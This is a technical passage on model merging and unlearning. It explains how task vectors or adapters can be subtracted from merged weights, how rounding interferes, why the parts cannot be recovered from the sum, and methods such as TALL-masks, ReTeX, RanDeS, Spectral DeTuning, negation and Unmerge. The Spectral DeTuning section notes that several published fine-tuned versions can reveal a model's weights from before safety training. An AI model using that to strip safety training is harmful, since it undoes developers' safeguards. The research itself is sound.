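The largest merger combined adapters for 2,500 Reddit tasks. SIFT-Masks reached 82% accuracy, compared with 59% for plain merging, 74% for one centrally trained model and 86% for the separate adapters. It needed 3 GB of storage, while the separate adapters took up 95 GB.

Kuo and colleagues also report that removal takes up to 250 times less compute than central retraining when 500 parties leave one after another. Central retraining has to learn the data of 499 parties after the first departure, 498 after the second, and so on, for a total of about 125,000. SIFT-Masks retrains only the party that is leaving, about 500 times in total. This ratio counts the parties retrained, and the advantage in training steps is smaller. Removing one party took 20 steps, while central training took at most 800, so the ratio in steps was at most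 40. Preparing the merger took more steps than central training, at 10,000 for 500 parties. TALL-masks would need 9,980 steps to remove a single party.

The good results of SIFT-Masks depend on the masks, so the operator must know whose request the merged model is serving. Kuo and colleagues tested the method with 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models fine-tuned on BBC news articles, treating each article as a task. They chose the mask by finding the article whose wording was most similar to the question. The result scored 48.6 on questions about the articles that had not been removed, compared with 55.0 for a centrally retrained model and 40.5 for the better of two approximate unlearning methods. SIFT-Masks also fell short of central training on Stack Overflow, where the users' data were similar. Accuracy did improve for the remaining parties when others left, because fewer task vectors interfered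 with theirs.

### Retraining a discarded task vector

An operator can save space by keeping only the sum and retraining a party's task vector when that party asks to leave, as Kuo and colleagues do. Storing the individual vectors for 2,500 fully fine-tuned models would have taken about 7 TB. The saving is less important for adapters, because 2,500 of them take 95 GB, or about 38 MB per party, and each party could easily store its own.

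Retraining requires the original data. The operator must either keep A's data for as long as A takes part, even though A may leave because it wants the data deleted, or have A supply the same data again in the same form.

The retrained vector must also match the original bit for bit. If retraining gives (2.9, −1) instead of (3, −1), subtracting it from (4, 1) leaves (1.1, 2), and the extra 0.1 is residue from A. Ordinary training runs don't match this closely, partly because training involves random choices and partly because processors round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Kuo and colleagues fix the random seeds, use deterministic versions of the low-level operations, and require an identical software and hardware environment.

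*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) tested whether such replays work on larger models. For each small batch in the original training, the system logs the examples, the random seed, the learning rate and the step the batch belongs to. A replay that followed this log from the same starting checkpoint exactly reproduced all 2,775,208,960 numbers in the state of a 2.8-billion-parameter model and the internal state of the optimiser, the algorithm that turns errors into weight changes. The log took up 4.1 MB, compared with 11.1 GB for the checkpoint. The replay took about 53 minutes, as long as the original run.

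Each of these tests ran on a single graphics processor, while large models train on many at once. PyTorch, which the tests used, does not guarantee identical results across releases, platforms or devices, so an operator may need to preserve the old environment for years. An operator also cannot create the log after a model has finished training.

Abdullah X's main purpose was to remove individual examples from a training run that mixes them with others. The replay replaces each deleted example with a blank that has zero weight. The result matched a separate run with the same blanks bit for bit, though both runs shared most of their code. When the remaining examples moved up to fill the gaps, a smaller model ended with different weights in all four tests. The definition of the retrained reference for a mixed run therefore has to include what happens to the gaps.

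Such a replay can start from the last checkpoint before the first deleted example, which helps only if the deleted examples came late. If m deleted examples lie at random positions in a single pass through the data, the operator must repeat about m/(m + 1) of the training on average, even with a checkpoint at every step. Deleting one example means repeating half the run, and deleting 20 means repeating about 95%. With separate task vectors, the operator repeats only the departing party's own run.

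### What rounding does to subtraction

All of this assumes exact arithmetic, but computers store each weight with a limited number of digits. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values differ by about 0.4% to 0.8% of the weight's size. When an operator adds an update to a weight, the computer rounds the stored result to the nearest available value, so an update smaller than half the gap between neighbouring values leaves the weight unchanged.

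*Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan, 2026) measured this loss for a small adapter on a 120-billion-parameter model. The median change to a weight was 1.5% of one step, and 2.6% of the changes reached half a step. After merging into BF16 weights, 34% of the update's overall size (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) survived. In a release of the same model that mixes 8-bit and 4-bit formats, 7% survived, and the weights in 4-bit format did not change. What survived in BF16 also pointed in a rather different direction from the original update, with a cosine similarity of about 0.26. Smaller updates lose more. Very early in training, when the adapter was still tiny, 7% of it survived in BF16.

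The loss can affect a model's behaviour. In *Scale-QLoRA* (2026), simple merging into 4-bit weights produced models that scored 75.6% and 74.4%, barely above the 74.0% and 73.9% of the base models without the adapter. The effect is milder in BF16 but still visible. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compared 51 models with their adapters merged and unmerged, and only three passed its test, which required the two versions to agree on at least 99% of 3,406 answers and to have nearly the same headline scores. *Sol-H3* (2026) reports that merging an adapter into a video generator's BF16 weights changed the output by 35%, compared with 6% when the merged weights stayed in a 32-bit format.

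When only one adapter was merged, subtracting its exact update usually restores the base weights, because rounding after the subtraction removes the error introduced by rounding at the merge. Each base weight was a value the number format could represent, and rounding moved the merged weight by at most half the gap between adjacent values. The subtraction therefore gives a number at most half a gap from the base weight, which normally rounds back to it. This can fail where the update pushed a weight into a range with wider gaps.

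The final rounding is essential, however. If the operator converts the merged BF16 weights to a finer format and subtracts the whole update without rounding the result, much of what it subtracts was never added. Based on the figures that Sandha and colleagues report, the result would differ from the base model by about 97% of the update's size, mostly in the direction opposite to the update.

With two parties, rounding can leave an effect of one party's contribution in the weight after subtraction. Suppose weights are rounded to whole numbers, the base weight is 0, and A and B each add 0.4. The sum, 0.8, rounds to 1. Subtracting A's 0.4 from that 1 leaves 0.6, which rounds to 1 again, although B's 0.4 alone would have rounded to 0. Rounding can also erase B's contribution. If A adds −0.4 and B adds 0.8, the sum is 0.4, which rounds to 0. Subtracting A's −0.4 from that 0 gives 0.4, which rounds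 to 0 again, although B's 0.8 alone would have rounded to 1. The operator can avoid both errors by keeping the sum in a finer format, subtracting there and rounding afterwards. Even 32-bit subtraction may differ in the last digit from a fresh sum of the remaining vectors, so "exact" strictly means exact up to that digit.

### Merging and unmerging adapters in practice

Hugging Face's PEFT, a common fine-tuning library, can merge an adapter into the base weights permanently or reversibly, as its guide *LoRA* describes. The function `merge_and_unload()` merges the adapter without keeping it in memory, while `merge_adapter()` keeps a copy of the adapter so that `unmerge_adapter()` can later restore the base model. The library can also combine several adapters into a new one with chosen coefficients, which leaves the base weights untouched. If one party leaves, the operator can delete the combined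 adapter and build another without that party's adapter.

The "base model" left after an adapter is removed may differ from the model that everyone started from. According to the current version of Hugging Face's *LoRA*, one way of preparing an adapter for training, LoRA-GA, first subtracts something from the base weights. Removing only the finished adapter would then leave the altered base. To remove everything the party changed, the operator needs the original base weights or a record of that first subtraction.

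Many operators never merge the adapters they serve, for reasons largely unrelated to withdrawal. *EpiLoRA* (2026) explains that merging produces a separate full model for each customer, so the server can no longer process different customers' requests in one batch. *The Other Half of the Memory Wall* (2026) describes a 4-bit model whose adapter stays in a separate 42 MB file because merging would have preserved only 18% of the adapter's effect on the model's output scores. Operators can remove an unmerged adapter by deleting its file, which leaves the base weights unchanged.

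A developer who plans ahead can merge without this loss. *QA-LoRA* (2023) restricts the adapter so that the whole update fits into the zero points, a small set of offsets that the software uses to convert low-precision weights back into ordinary numbers. The low-precision weights stay the same, so an operator who has saved the old zero points can undo the merge by restoring them.

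## Why the merged weights alone do not reveal the parts

An operator who has lost A's task vector cannot subtract it. The merged weights alone do not determine the vector, so the operator cannot recover it by examining the merged model.

### More unknowns than equations

Suppose the operator knows the base model and knows that the merged model is a plain sum of two task vectors. In the two-weight example, the operator has (4, 1) and wants to find A's vector (a₁, a₂) and B's vector (b₁, b₂). The merger supplies two equations:

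a₁ + b₁ = 4

a₂ + b₂ = 1

If A's and B's vectors add up to (4, 1), the two resulting equations have four unknowns, so every choice of A's vector has a matching choice of B's. The true vectors, (3, −1) and (1, 2), fit the equations, but so do (2, 0) and (2, 1), or (100, 0) and (−96, 1). In general, K parties have K × d unknown entries in a model with d weights, while the merged model gives only d equations. That leaves (K − 1) × d numbers undetermined, or 7 billion for two parties and a model with 7 billion weights. A larger model doesn't help, because each additional weight adds one equation and K unknowns.

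No test of the merged model's behaviour can reveal the parts either, because the model's outputs depend only on its weights, and these are the same for every pair of vectors that adds up to (4, 1).

If the operator knows nothing that distinguishes the parties, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error gives each party an equal share of the sum, here (2, 0.5). This estimate becomes less accurate as the number of parties grows. When K task vectors are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine similarity between their sum and any one of them is 1/√K, which is 0.71 for two parties and 0.1 for 100.

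### Information that can separate the parts

Sparsity can help because a party that changed only some of the weights contributes fewer unknown entries. If A trained only the first weight and B only the second, (4, 1) must be the sum of (4, 0) and (0, 1). This works only if the operator knows which weights each party trained. If the operator knows only that the two sets do not overlap, each changed weight could belong to either party, so there are four possible splits in this example and 2^d in a model where all d weights changed.

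Knowing that each update has low rank removes much more of the uncertainty, but not all of it. Suppose A and B have each trained a rank-1 adapter for a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and their updates add up to a matrix with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). The table shows two ways to split this matrix into rank-1 updates.

| | One update | The other update |
|---|---|---|
| First split | (1, 0) and (0, 0) | (0, 0) and (0, 1) |
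| Second split | (½, ½) and (½, ½) | (½, −½) and (−½, ½) |

When two rank-r adapters have a sum of rank 2r, the sum leaves 2r² numbers per layer undetermined. The sum is the product of two combined factors, and mixing the 2r columns of the first while undoing the mixing in the second leaves the product unchanged. The mixing has 4r² free numbers, but 2r² of them only change how each party's adapter is factored, not the adapter itself. At rank 16, this leaves 512 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million for unrestricted task vectors in a 4,096 by 4,096 layer. Different choices of these 512 numbers can still produce very different adapters.

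The uncertainty is greater if the adapters share directions. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) extracted a shared low-rank subspace for each layer from 500 adapters trained on different tasks for the same Mistral-7B model. If two rank-16 adapters used exactly the same 16 output directions in the layer above, 65,536 numbers would remain undetermined instead of 512.

A sum of a sparse part and a low-rank part can also be ambiguous. For example, a matrix with a single non-zero row is both sparse and of rank 1, so it could belong to either part. *Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment* (2026) discusses this problem and gives a condition under which the directions shared by the low-rank updates can still be identified if there is no noise.

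A second merger of the same models supplies the missing equations. If the operator also merges A and B with coefficients of ¼ and ¾, the result is (1.5, 1.25). The equations for the first weight are then a₁ + b₁ = 4 and ¼a₁ + ¾b₁ = 1.5, so a₁ = 3 and b₁ = 1. The second weight works the same way. In general, K mergers determine the vectors of K parties if no merger's list of coefficients is a linear combination of the others'. An operator who publishes a new sum whenever a party joins therefore reveals each new party's vector, which is the difference between the new sum and the previous one.

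Rounding errors can spoil this method when the merged models have similar coefficients. In *VibeTraining-Bench*, one merged model used 0.25 and 0.75, and another used 0.30 and 0.70. If both were plain weighted averages, the first original model's weights equal 15 times the second merged model's weights minus 14 times the first merged model's weights. This calculation can multiply rounding errors by up to 29, and in a 16-bit format those errors may already be larger than many of the changes made by fine-tuning.

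### Masks computed from the original models

Several methods restore nearly all of the original models' performance after a merger by keeping additional information or by transforming the models before adding them. *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of these methods, TALL-masks. It stores the sum of the task vectors and, for each task, a mask that marks which entries of the sum to use.

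The mask makes the result as close as possible to the original task vector. For a given weight, let t be the entry in the party's task vector and s the entry in the sum. The mask can keep s, which leaves an error of |s − t|, or replace it with zero, which leaves an error of |t|. It should therefore keep the entry when

|t| ≥ |s − t|

For A's first weight, |t| is 3 and |s − t| is 1, so the mask keeps the 4. For A's second weight, |t| is 1 and |s − t| is 2, so the mask sets the entry to zero. The masks therefore give (4, 0) for A instead of (3, −1), and (0, 1) for B instead of (1, 2). No mask can return the 3, because a mask only keeps or deletes entries of the sum. In practice, Wang and colleagues multiply |s − t| by a factor between 0.2 and 0.6, chosen for each task using held-out data. With a factor of 0.5 or less, A's mask would keep both entries and return the whole sum, (4, 1).

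When s is positive, the mask under the basic rule records whether t is at least half of s. A's mask therefore shows that A's first entry is at least 2 and its second entry is less than 0.5. The mask holds one yes-or-no value per weight, and computing it requires A's original task vector, as it does in SIFT-Masks.

On large networks, Wang and colleagues used the masks to keep more than 99% of the separate models' accuracy across 20 image classification tasks while reducing storage from 57 to 8.2 gigabits. The masks take up roughly a fifth of the remaining storage. On eleven language tasks, the method kept 96% to 98% of the original accuracy. This accuracy depends on having the right masks. Masks of the same size that kept only the largest 10% of parameters gave 75.3% accuracy on the 20 image tasks, compared with 90.6% for TALL-masks.

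Wang and colleagues conclude that merging preserves the information needed for each task, but that interference between tasks prevents the merged model from using it. To test this, they trained only a random eighth of a CLIP model's weights for each of eight tasks, with no overlap between tasks. The sum of the task vectors therefore contained every entry of each vector unchanged. Task arithmetic still kept only 76.6% of the separate models' accuracy, almost the same as the 77.0% it kept after ordinary fine-tuning.

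The experiment is good evidence that a merged model can lose accuracy even when no two tasks change the same weight. It does not show that the eight parts can be found from the sum alone. Restoring a task's model requires the list of weights trained for that task, and without the list each weight could belong to any of the eight tasks. After ordinary fine-tuning, different tasks do change the same weights, so even the best mask recovers only an approximation of a task's model.

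Masks also do not divide the sum into shares. Wang and colleagues found some weights that several tasks' masks keep and others that no mask keeps. For example, if three parties each contribute 1 to a weight, the sum is 3, and all three masks delete it under the basic rule because 1 is less than half of 3. An operator who tried to remove A's contribution by deleting every weight that A's mask keeps could therefore damage the other parties' models and still leave some of A's contribution in place.

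### Offsets trained on the original weights

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recover Task Experts from a Multi-Task Merged Model*, use a correction instead of a mask. Their method, ReTeX, adds an offset to the merged weights for each task. If the merged model is the average (2, 0.5), the exact offset for A is (1, −1.5), which gives (3, −1). For a merger θ with coefficients λᵢ, they show that A's original model is

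θ_A = [θ − (1 − Σλᵢ)θ₀ − (the sum of λᵢθᵢ over all other parties)] / λ_A

The sum Σλᵢ includes A's coefficient. To use this formula, an operator without A's model needs the base model and the weighted sum of all the other parties' models.

ReTeX avoids storing the original models by training a module to produce approximate offsets. During training, the module produces an offset for a randomly chosen task, and the loss is the squared distance between the corrected weights and that task's original model. This requires the original weights but none of the task's training examples. The operator can discard the original models afterwards because the module stores, in compressed form, how each one differs from the merged model.

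That compressed version can be fairly large. For eight tasks and a 768 by 768 layer, a module with rank 256 (a setting that Jung and colleagues tested) and eight numbers to represent each task would store about 1.8 million numbers. This is three times as many as the layer, but fewer than the 4.7 million in eight separate copies. Jung and colleagues also describe a more compact version.

To recognise which task an input belongs to, ReTeX stores the average and main directions of variation of the merged model's activations for each task. It computes these by running 64 examples from the task's original training set through the model. With this information, ReTeX reached over 95% of the separate models' average performance on both image and language tasks.

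### Keys and the noise that remains

Another approach scrambles each model differently before adding them up, so that a key can later bring one of them forward. In *Superposition of many models into one*, Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019) give every model its own key C, such as a random list of plus and minus signs. The stored weights are

W = W₁C₁⁻¹ + W₂C₂⁻¹ + … + W_K C_K⁻¹

Multiplying W by the first model's key cancels C₁⁻¹ and gives W₁, but the other models are still there:

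W C₁ = W₁ + W₂C₂⁻¹C₁ + … + W_K C_K⁻¹C₁

In the two-weight example, let A's key be (+, +) and B's key (+, −). B's vector (1, 2) becomes (1, −2), and adding A's gives (4, −3). Applying A's key returns (4, −3) instead of (3, −1), and applying B's key returns (4, 3) instead of (1, 2). The error in A's vector is (1, −2), which has the same length as B's vector because flipping signs does not change length.

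The key makes the error in the weights unrelated to the retrieved model, so in a layer with many inputs its effects on the output mostly cancel out, even though the error itself is no smaller. Cheung and colleagues estimate that, for K models of similar size and a layer with M inputs, the remaining noise in an output is proportional to √((K − 1)/M). This factor is 0.1 for 11 models and 1,000 inputs, and about 0.32 for 101 models with the same number of inputs.

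Someone who has every key still has only d stored numbers from which to recover K × d unknown ones. Exact retrieval is possible if each model uses few enough input directions that the keys can move the models into separate directions. Otherwise, some noise remains.

Cheung and colleagues trained one network on 50 versions of a digit recognition task, each with the pixels in a different order, and used a new key for each version. At the end, average accuracy on the last ten versions was 97.6% with sign keys and 61.8% without keys. The network learned the tasks one after another with the keys already in use, so it could adapt to the noise from earlier tasks as it learned each new one, which is not possible when merging finished models.

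*RanDeS* (Zhou, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to finished models. It shuffles the layers of each task vector, flips the signs of randomly chosen columns, and then adds up the vectors. A random seed can reproduce each transformation, so adding another model takes almost no additional storage. For 20 large CLIP models, the base model and the sum together took up 2.87 GB, compared with 25.84 GB for the separate models. On eight tasks with a smaller CLIP model, accuracy was 89.6% with sign flips alone, 81.3% with shuffling alone, and 89.9% with both, compared with 90.3% for the separate models.

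TALL-masks, ReTeX and RanDeS were all tested by their developers on the same 20 image classification tasks with the large CLIP model. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The ordinary mergers are task arithmetic for TALL-masks and RanDeS, and plain averaging for ReTeX.

| Method | Additional information or preparation | Ordinary merger | With the method | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
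| TALL-masks | One bit per weight for each task | 74.0 | 93.7 | 94.7 |
| ReTeX | Trained offset module and activation statistics | 71.6 | 93.6 | 94.8 |
| RanDeS | Scrambling before the merger and one seed per task | 73.8 | 93.5 | 94.2 |

A seed contains no information about a party's model, so RanDeS needs the least storage of the three. But the operator has to scramble the task vectors before adding them, because applying a key to an ordinary sum would only scramble the sum. Both RanDeS and the earlier superposition method use keys to fit more models into the same space, and their experiments do not test whether a key would keep one party's model secret from another.

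### Reversible merging keeps more than one model

Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri (2025), in *Towards Reversible Model Merging for Low-Rank Weights*, address the shortage of equations by storing more numbers. They keep a small set of shared components, equivalent to two or more models, instead of one merged model, and can approximately rebuild each original from that set.

The method works on the rows and columns of the adapters' thin matrices. For each position, it averages the corresponding lists of r numbers from all n adapters. It then uses the singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a set of vectors, to find the p directions that best describe how the lists differ from this average. The operator stores the average, the p directions and p coefficients for each adapter, which takes p(r + n) + r numbers per position instead of rn.

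For eight adapters of rank 16, two directions take up 50% of the original storage and three take up 69%. Recovery is far from complete at these sizes. On eight language tasks, the separate adapters averaged 77.7, while the rebuilt ones averaged 51.4 with two directions and 58.6 with three. Ordinary mergers scored between 40.6 and 41.9, though these added the adapters' factors separately, which multiplies one party's factors by another's.

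Reversing the merger exactly would take more space than storing the original adapters. Eight unrelated lists differ from their average in seven directions, and storing all seven would require 184 numbers for each position, compared with 128 for the original adapters. The method saves space only when it discards some of the differences between the adapters or when the adapters have much in common. Deleting A's coefficients does not fully remove A's contribution, because A's adapter also influenced the average and the shared directions.

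### Recovering a shared base model

Low rank can be enough when several separate models are available. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, consider someone who has several fine-tuned versions of a base model but not the base model itself. Each version already has a different adapter merged into its weights. In every layer, version i is therefore W + Mᵢ, where W is the unknown base matrix and Mᵢ is a low-rank update. Their method, Spectral DeTuning, works as follows:

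1. Average all the versions to get a first estimate of W.
2. Subtract this estimate from each version, and take the best low-rank approximation of the difference as an estimate of Mᵢ.
3. Subtract each estimated Mᵢ from its version, and average the results to get a better estimate of W.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop improving.

The method starts with a lower rank than the adapters have and raises it gradually, which makes it faster and more accurate. It needs no training data and never has to run the models.

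Horwitz and colleagues recovered the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion from five public adapters. The squared error per weight, averaged on a logarithmic scale, was about 10⁻¹⁸, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁸ for a simple average of the five versions. For the language model Mistral-7B, they used twelve versions with ordinary fine-tuning and eight with further training on human preferences. In both cases, the recovered model gave very similar answers to the model before that stage of training. A developer who publishes several such versions may therefore reveal the model as it was before safety training.

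The method works because each additional version adds many more equations than unknowns. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer and rank-16 adapters, a new version adds 16.8 million equations but only about 131,000 unknowns. Two versions are still not enough, because their difference, M₁ − M₂, can be split into two low-rank updates in as many ways as the sum of two adapters can.

Once W is known, subtracting it from each version gives that version's update, so Spectral DeTuning can recover the parties' task vectors as well as the base if their models are available separately. It could help an operator who has the individual models but has lost the base, or is unsure which base they share. Horwitz and colleagues also show that a version with a different base is easy to detect, because its difference from the others does not have low rank. But if an operator has only one merger of several adapters, and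 so only one matrix per layer, the method cannot separate the adapters.

Horwitz and colleagues left other kinds of fine-tuning for later research and expected full fine-tuning to be the hardest case, since it need not produce low-rank updates. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) examined whether the size and singular values of an adapter's update reveal how many examples the adapter was trained on, using 210 versions of Stable Diffusion with training sets of one to six examples. If so, someone who recovers a party's update may also learn something about its training data.

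### Why recovered behaviour is not recovered weights

Matching the original model's performance is much easier than matching its weights. Since (1, 2) and (2, 1) both compute 2x in the two-weight network, even a perfect record of B's behaviour would not determine B's task vector. Large networks can also compute the same function with different weights. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) cites earlier research in which copying about 0.01% of a fine-tuned model's parameters into the base model, and leaving the rest at their base values, preserved more than 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance on the task.

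With RanDeS, the retrieved weights can be further from the original than the base model's weights are. Suppose 20 task vectors are orthogonal and equally long, and λ is 1. The retrieved model also contains the scrambled vectors of the other 19 parties, so its distance from the original is √19, or about 4.4, times the length of one task vector. The base model is only one task vector's length away. With 20 such vectors, the base model is closer to the original whenever λ is greater than 0.1.

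Average performance can also hide large differences on individual tasks. In the language experiments with ReTeX, the model recovered for WSC, a test of whether a model understands what a pronoun refers to, scored 48.0% and the original 79.2%. For Winogrande, a similar test, the recovered model scored 95.0% and the original 74.7%. Exact copies would have scored the same as the originals. Models produced by some other merging methods also scored far above the original on Winogrande, so that gap may partly reflect the test or how well the original was trained.

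The distinction matters most when an operator tries to use a recovered model to remove A's contribution, because a model that works well enough for A's users may still be useless for removal. Subtracting A's masked vector (4, 0) from the sum (4, 1) leaves (0, 1), although B's vector is (1, 2). With keys, A's retrieved vector is the whole stored sum with A's scrambling undone, so scrambling it again and subtracting it from the sum leaves nothing, which removes B's contribution too.

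With only the merged weights and the base model, a party can recover the sum of the task vectors, but not its own vector or the number of parties. The party can train a new model to imitate the merged model on the party's own tasks, but the copy would also reproduce the effects of the other parties' contributions. An operator who has neither A's vector nor a second merger needs other evidence of what A contributed, such as the data that *Unmerge* uses to estimate the missing part.

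## Estimating a lost contribution and subtracting it

If nobody has kept A's task vector but somebody still has some of A's data, the operator can train a substitute for the vector and subtract that. The usual method, negation, has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on A's data.
2. Subtract the copy's weights before this training from its weights afterwards. The difference is an estimate of A's task vector.
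3. Multiply the estimate by a scale α and subtract it from the merged model.

The copy can start from the base model, as A's own model did, or from the merged model. Negation doesn't require all of A's original data, the random seeds or the old software, which an operator would need to retrain a discarded vector bit for bit. But the estimate can differ from A's vector even when it reproduces A's behaviour exactly. In the two-weight network, A's model (3, −1) and the weights (1, −3) both compute −3x. If fine-tuning on A's data ends at (1, −3), subtracting those weights from the merged model (4, 1) leaves (3, 4), which computes 12x, whereas B's model computes 2x.

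### The first forgetting experiments

Negation began as a way to make a model worse at a chosen task. In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues subtracted task vectors from CLIP. They compared this with subtracting a random vector that matched the task vector's size in every layer, and with gradient ascent, which trains the model to increase its loss on the target data. The table gives accuracy in percent for a smaller CLIP model and the largest one they tried. The target figure is an average over eight tasks, and the control task is ImageNet, a general set of photographs.

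| Edit | Smaller model, target | Smaller model, control | Largest model, target | Largest model, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3 | 63.4 | 64.8 | 75.5 |
| Subtract the task vector | 24.0 | 60.9 | 19.0 | 72.9 |
| Subtract a random vector | 45.7 | 61.5 | 60.9 | 72.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.7 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 16.3 |

In the largest model, the random vector reduced control accuracy by exactly as much as the task vector did, but it barely affected the target tasks. The forgetting therefore came from the task vector's direction, not its size. Gradient ascent removed the target ability by severely degrading the whole model.

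The same method worked on text. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector of weight changes from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9 on ordinary text. Subtracting a random vector instead changed neither figure.

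These experiments aimed to minimize accuracy on the target task, which is a different goal from removing A's contribution. *NegMerge* (Kim, Han and Choe, 2025) describes the usual procedure as finding the lowest target accuracy that still preserves at least 95% of the original control accuracy. A merged model that had never included A would still have roughly the base model's ability at A's task, or more if the other parties' training helped. For the largest CLIP model, that would mean about 65% accuracy, not 19%. An operator using negation for removal should therefore choose a smaller α and stop near the base model's accuracy.

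### When subtraction leaves other parties' inputs alone

Ortiz-Jiménez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, attribute much of the success of task arithmetic to weight disentanglement, the ideal case in which each party's task vector affects only that party's inputs. For two parties and any coefficients a and b in the relevant range, the merged network f then satisfies

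f(x; θ₀ + aτ_A + bτ_B) = f(x; θ₀ + aτ_A) on A's inputs

f(x; θ₀ + aτ_A + bτ_B) = f(x; θ₀ + bτ_B) on B's inputs

The operator could then reduce a to zero, or even overshoot into negative values, without changing any output on B's inputs.

This condition fails when A's and B's input directions overlap. Consider a single layer that multiplies its two inputs by two weights and adds the results. Suppose all of A's inputs are multiples of (1, 0) and A's task vector is (3, 0). If B's inputs are multiples of (0, 1), A's vector doesn't affect B's outputs, and an error in estimating it does B no harm. If B's inputs are instead multiples of (0.6, 0.8), A's vector adds 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to the output for the input (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting an estimate of (4, 0) would then lower that output by 2.4, which is 0.6 too much.

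Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that disentanglement emerges during pre-training, the general training that produces the base model. How it emerges is still an open question. They also found that task arithmetic works better on a linearised network, which replaces the original with a straight-line approximation around the base weights:

f_lin(x; θ₀ + τ) = f(x; θ₀) + τ · g(x)

Here g(x) lists how much the output for x changes with each weight. In a linearised network, the effects of two task vectors add up, so B's vector cannot change the effect of A's. A's vector can still change the outputs for B's inputs, because τ_A · g(x) need not be zero for those inputs. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the best single task vector reduced target accuracy to 23.6% in the ordinary version of the smaller CLIP model and to 8.9% in the linearised version, with control accuracy between 60% and 61% in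 both. However, a linearised network usually takes two to three times as long to run.

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vector Bases*, derive a limit on the damage to other tasks. Subtracting one task's vector from the base model, with a scale of at most 1, raises the loss on another task by at most

L · C · (3/2 + ε)

where L limits how sharply that task's loss can curve, C limits the squared length of the task vectors, and ε measures the largest overlap between any two of them. Less overlap gives a tighter limit, but even with ε = 0 the limit is 1.5LC. Orthogonal task vectors alone therefore do not guarantee that subtraction will leave the other tasks unharmed. If the operator has only a compressed copy of the vector, 3/2 + ε becomes 5/2 + 2ε, and a further term grows with the error in the copy.

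Subtracting an approximate copy of a task vector can be enough to make a model forget the task. Zeng and colleagues compressed eight CLIP task vectors into four shared ones, rebuilt an approximation of each original and subtracted it. With one form of compression, target accuracy in the largest model fell to 17.8%, compared with 19.0% when the true vectors were subtracted. In the smaller model, it fell only to 31.9%, compared with 24.0% for the true vectors. Subtracting vectors rebuilt from four random directions left both models near their original accuracy. As in the earlier experiments, these figures measure how much ability the subtraction destroyed, not how close the result came to a model that had never learned the task.

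### Keeping only the changes that several runs share

An operator who fine-tunes on A's data may choose different settings, such as the learning rate, from the ones A used. Kim and colleagues found that these choices can change target accuracy after subtraction by up to 15 percentage points. Their method, NegMerge, combines 10 to 30 fine-tuning runs with different settings. It averages the runs' changes to each weight if they all have the same sign, and otherwise sets the change to zero. The operator then subtracts the combined changes, which alters only 5% to 10% of the weights.

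The idea is that changes shared by all runs come from the data, while the others come from the settings. As a check, Kim and colleagues subtracted only the changes on which the runs disagreed. On a car recognition task, this left target accuracy at 40.2%, compared with 31.7% for a plain average of the runs and 27.4% for NegMerge. Across all eight tasks, NegMerge improved modestly on the best single run, with target accuracy of 20.8% instead of 23.6% in the smaller CLIP model and 17.3% instead of 19.2% in the largest.

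However, changes that recur across runs on A's data may not be unique to A. If A's and B's data both require a skill, every run on A's data will strengthen it, and subtracting the recurring changes will weaken it for B as well.

### Finding the contribution inside the merged weights

*Unmerge* (Haoran Tang, Andrew Tan and Rajiv Khanna, Purdue University, September 2026) addresses this problem by searching for the part of the existing task vector that the model uses on the departing data but not on the remaining data. The method does not fine-tune on the departing data.

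The method relies on a property of how networks learn. Each training step changes a layer's weights by multiples of the inputs that the layer received. What A's data contributed to a layer should therefore lie mostly along the directions of A's inputs to that layer. This is only approximately true, because those inputs shift as earlier layers change. For each layer, the operator proceeds as follows:

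1. Subtract the base weights from the current weights to get the merged task vector τ_m, written as a matrix.
2. Run the data to forget and the data to retain through the model, and record the inputs that reach the layer.
3. Find a small set of directions Q_F that describes the inputs from the data to forget, and another set Q_R for the data to retain.
4. Find the forget component τ_F, a matrix restricted to the directions in Q_F, that minimises the objective below.
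5. Multiply τ_F by a scale α and subtract it from the layer's weights.

Tang and colleagues tested two ways of choosing Q_F. One uses the directions in which the inputs to be forgotten vary most. The other trains linear classifiers to distinguish the data to be forgotten from the data to be retained, and uses the directions those classifiers rely on.

The objective has three terms:

‖(τ_m − τ_F)P_F‖² + λ‖τ_F P_R‖² + γ‖τ_F‖²

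P_F and P_R project onto the directions in Q_F and Q_R, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. The first term is small if little of the merged task vector still responds to the data to forget. The second is small if the subtraction hardly affects the data to retain, and the third limits the size of the subtraction. λ and γ weight the second and third terms.

The minimum has an exact formula. If C = Q_FᵀQ_R records the overlap between the two sets of directions, then

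τ_F = τ_m Q_F [(1 + γ)I + λCCᵀ]⁻¹ Q_Fᵀ

For a suitable choice of directions, the formula multiplies the part of τ_m along each one by

1 / (1 + γ + λσ²)

where σ is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the directions to retain. With λ = 5 and γ = 0.5, which Tang and colleagues used for some models, the factor is 0.67 for a direction that only the data to forget use (σ = 0) and 0.15 for one that both sets of data share completely (σ = 1).

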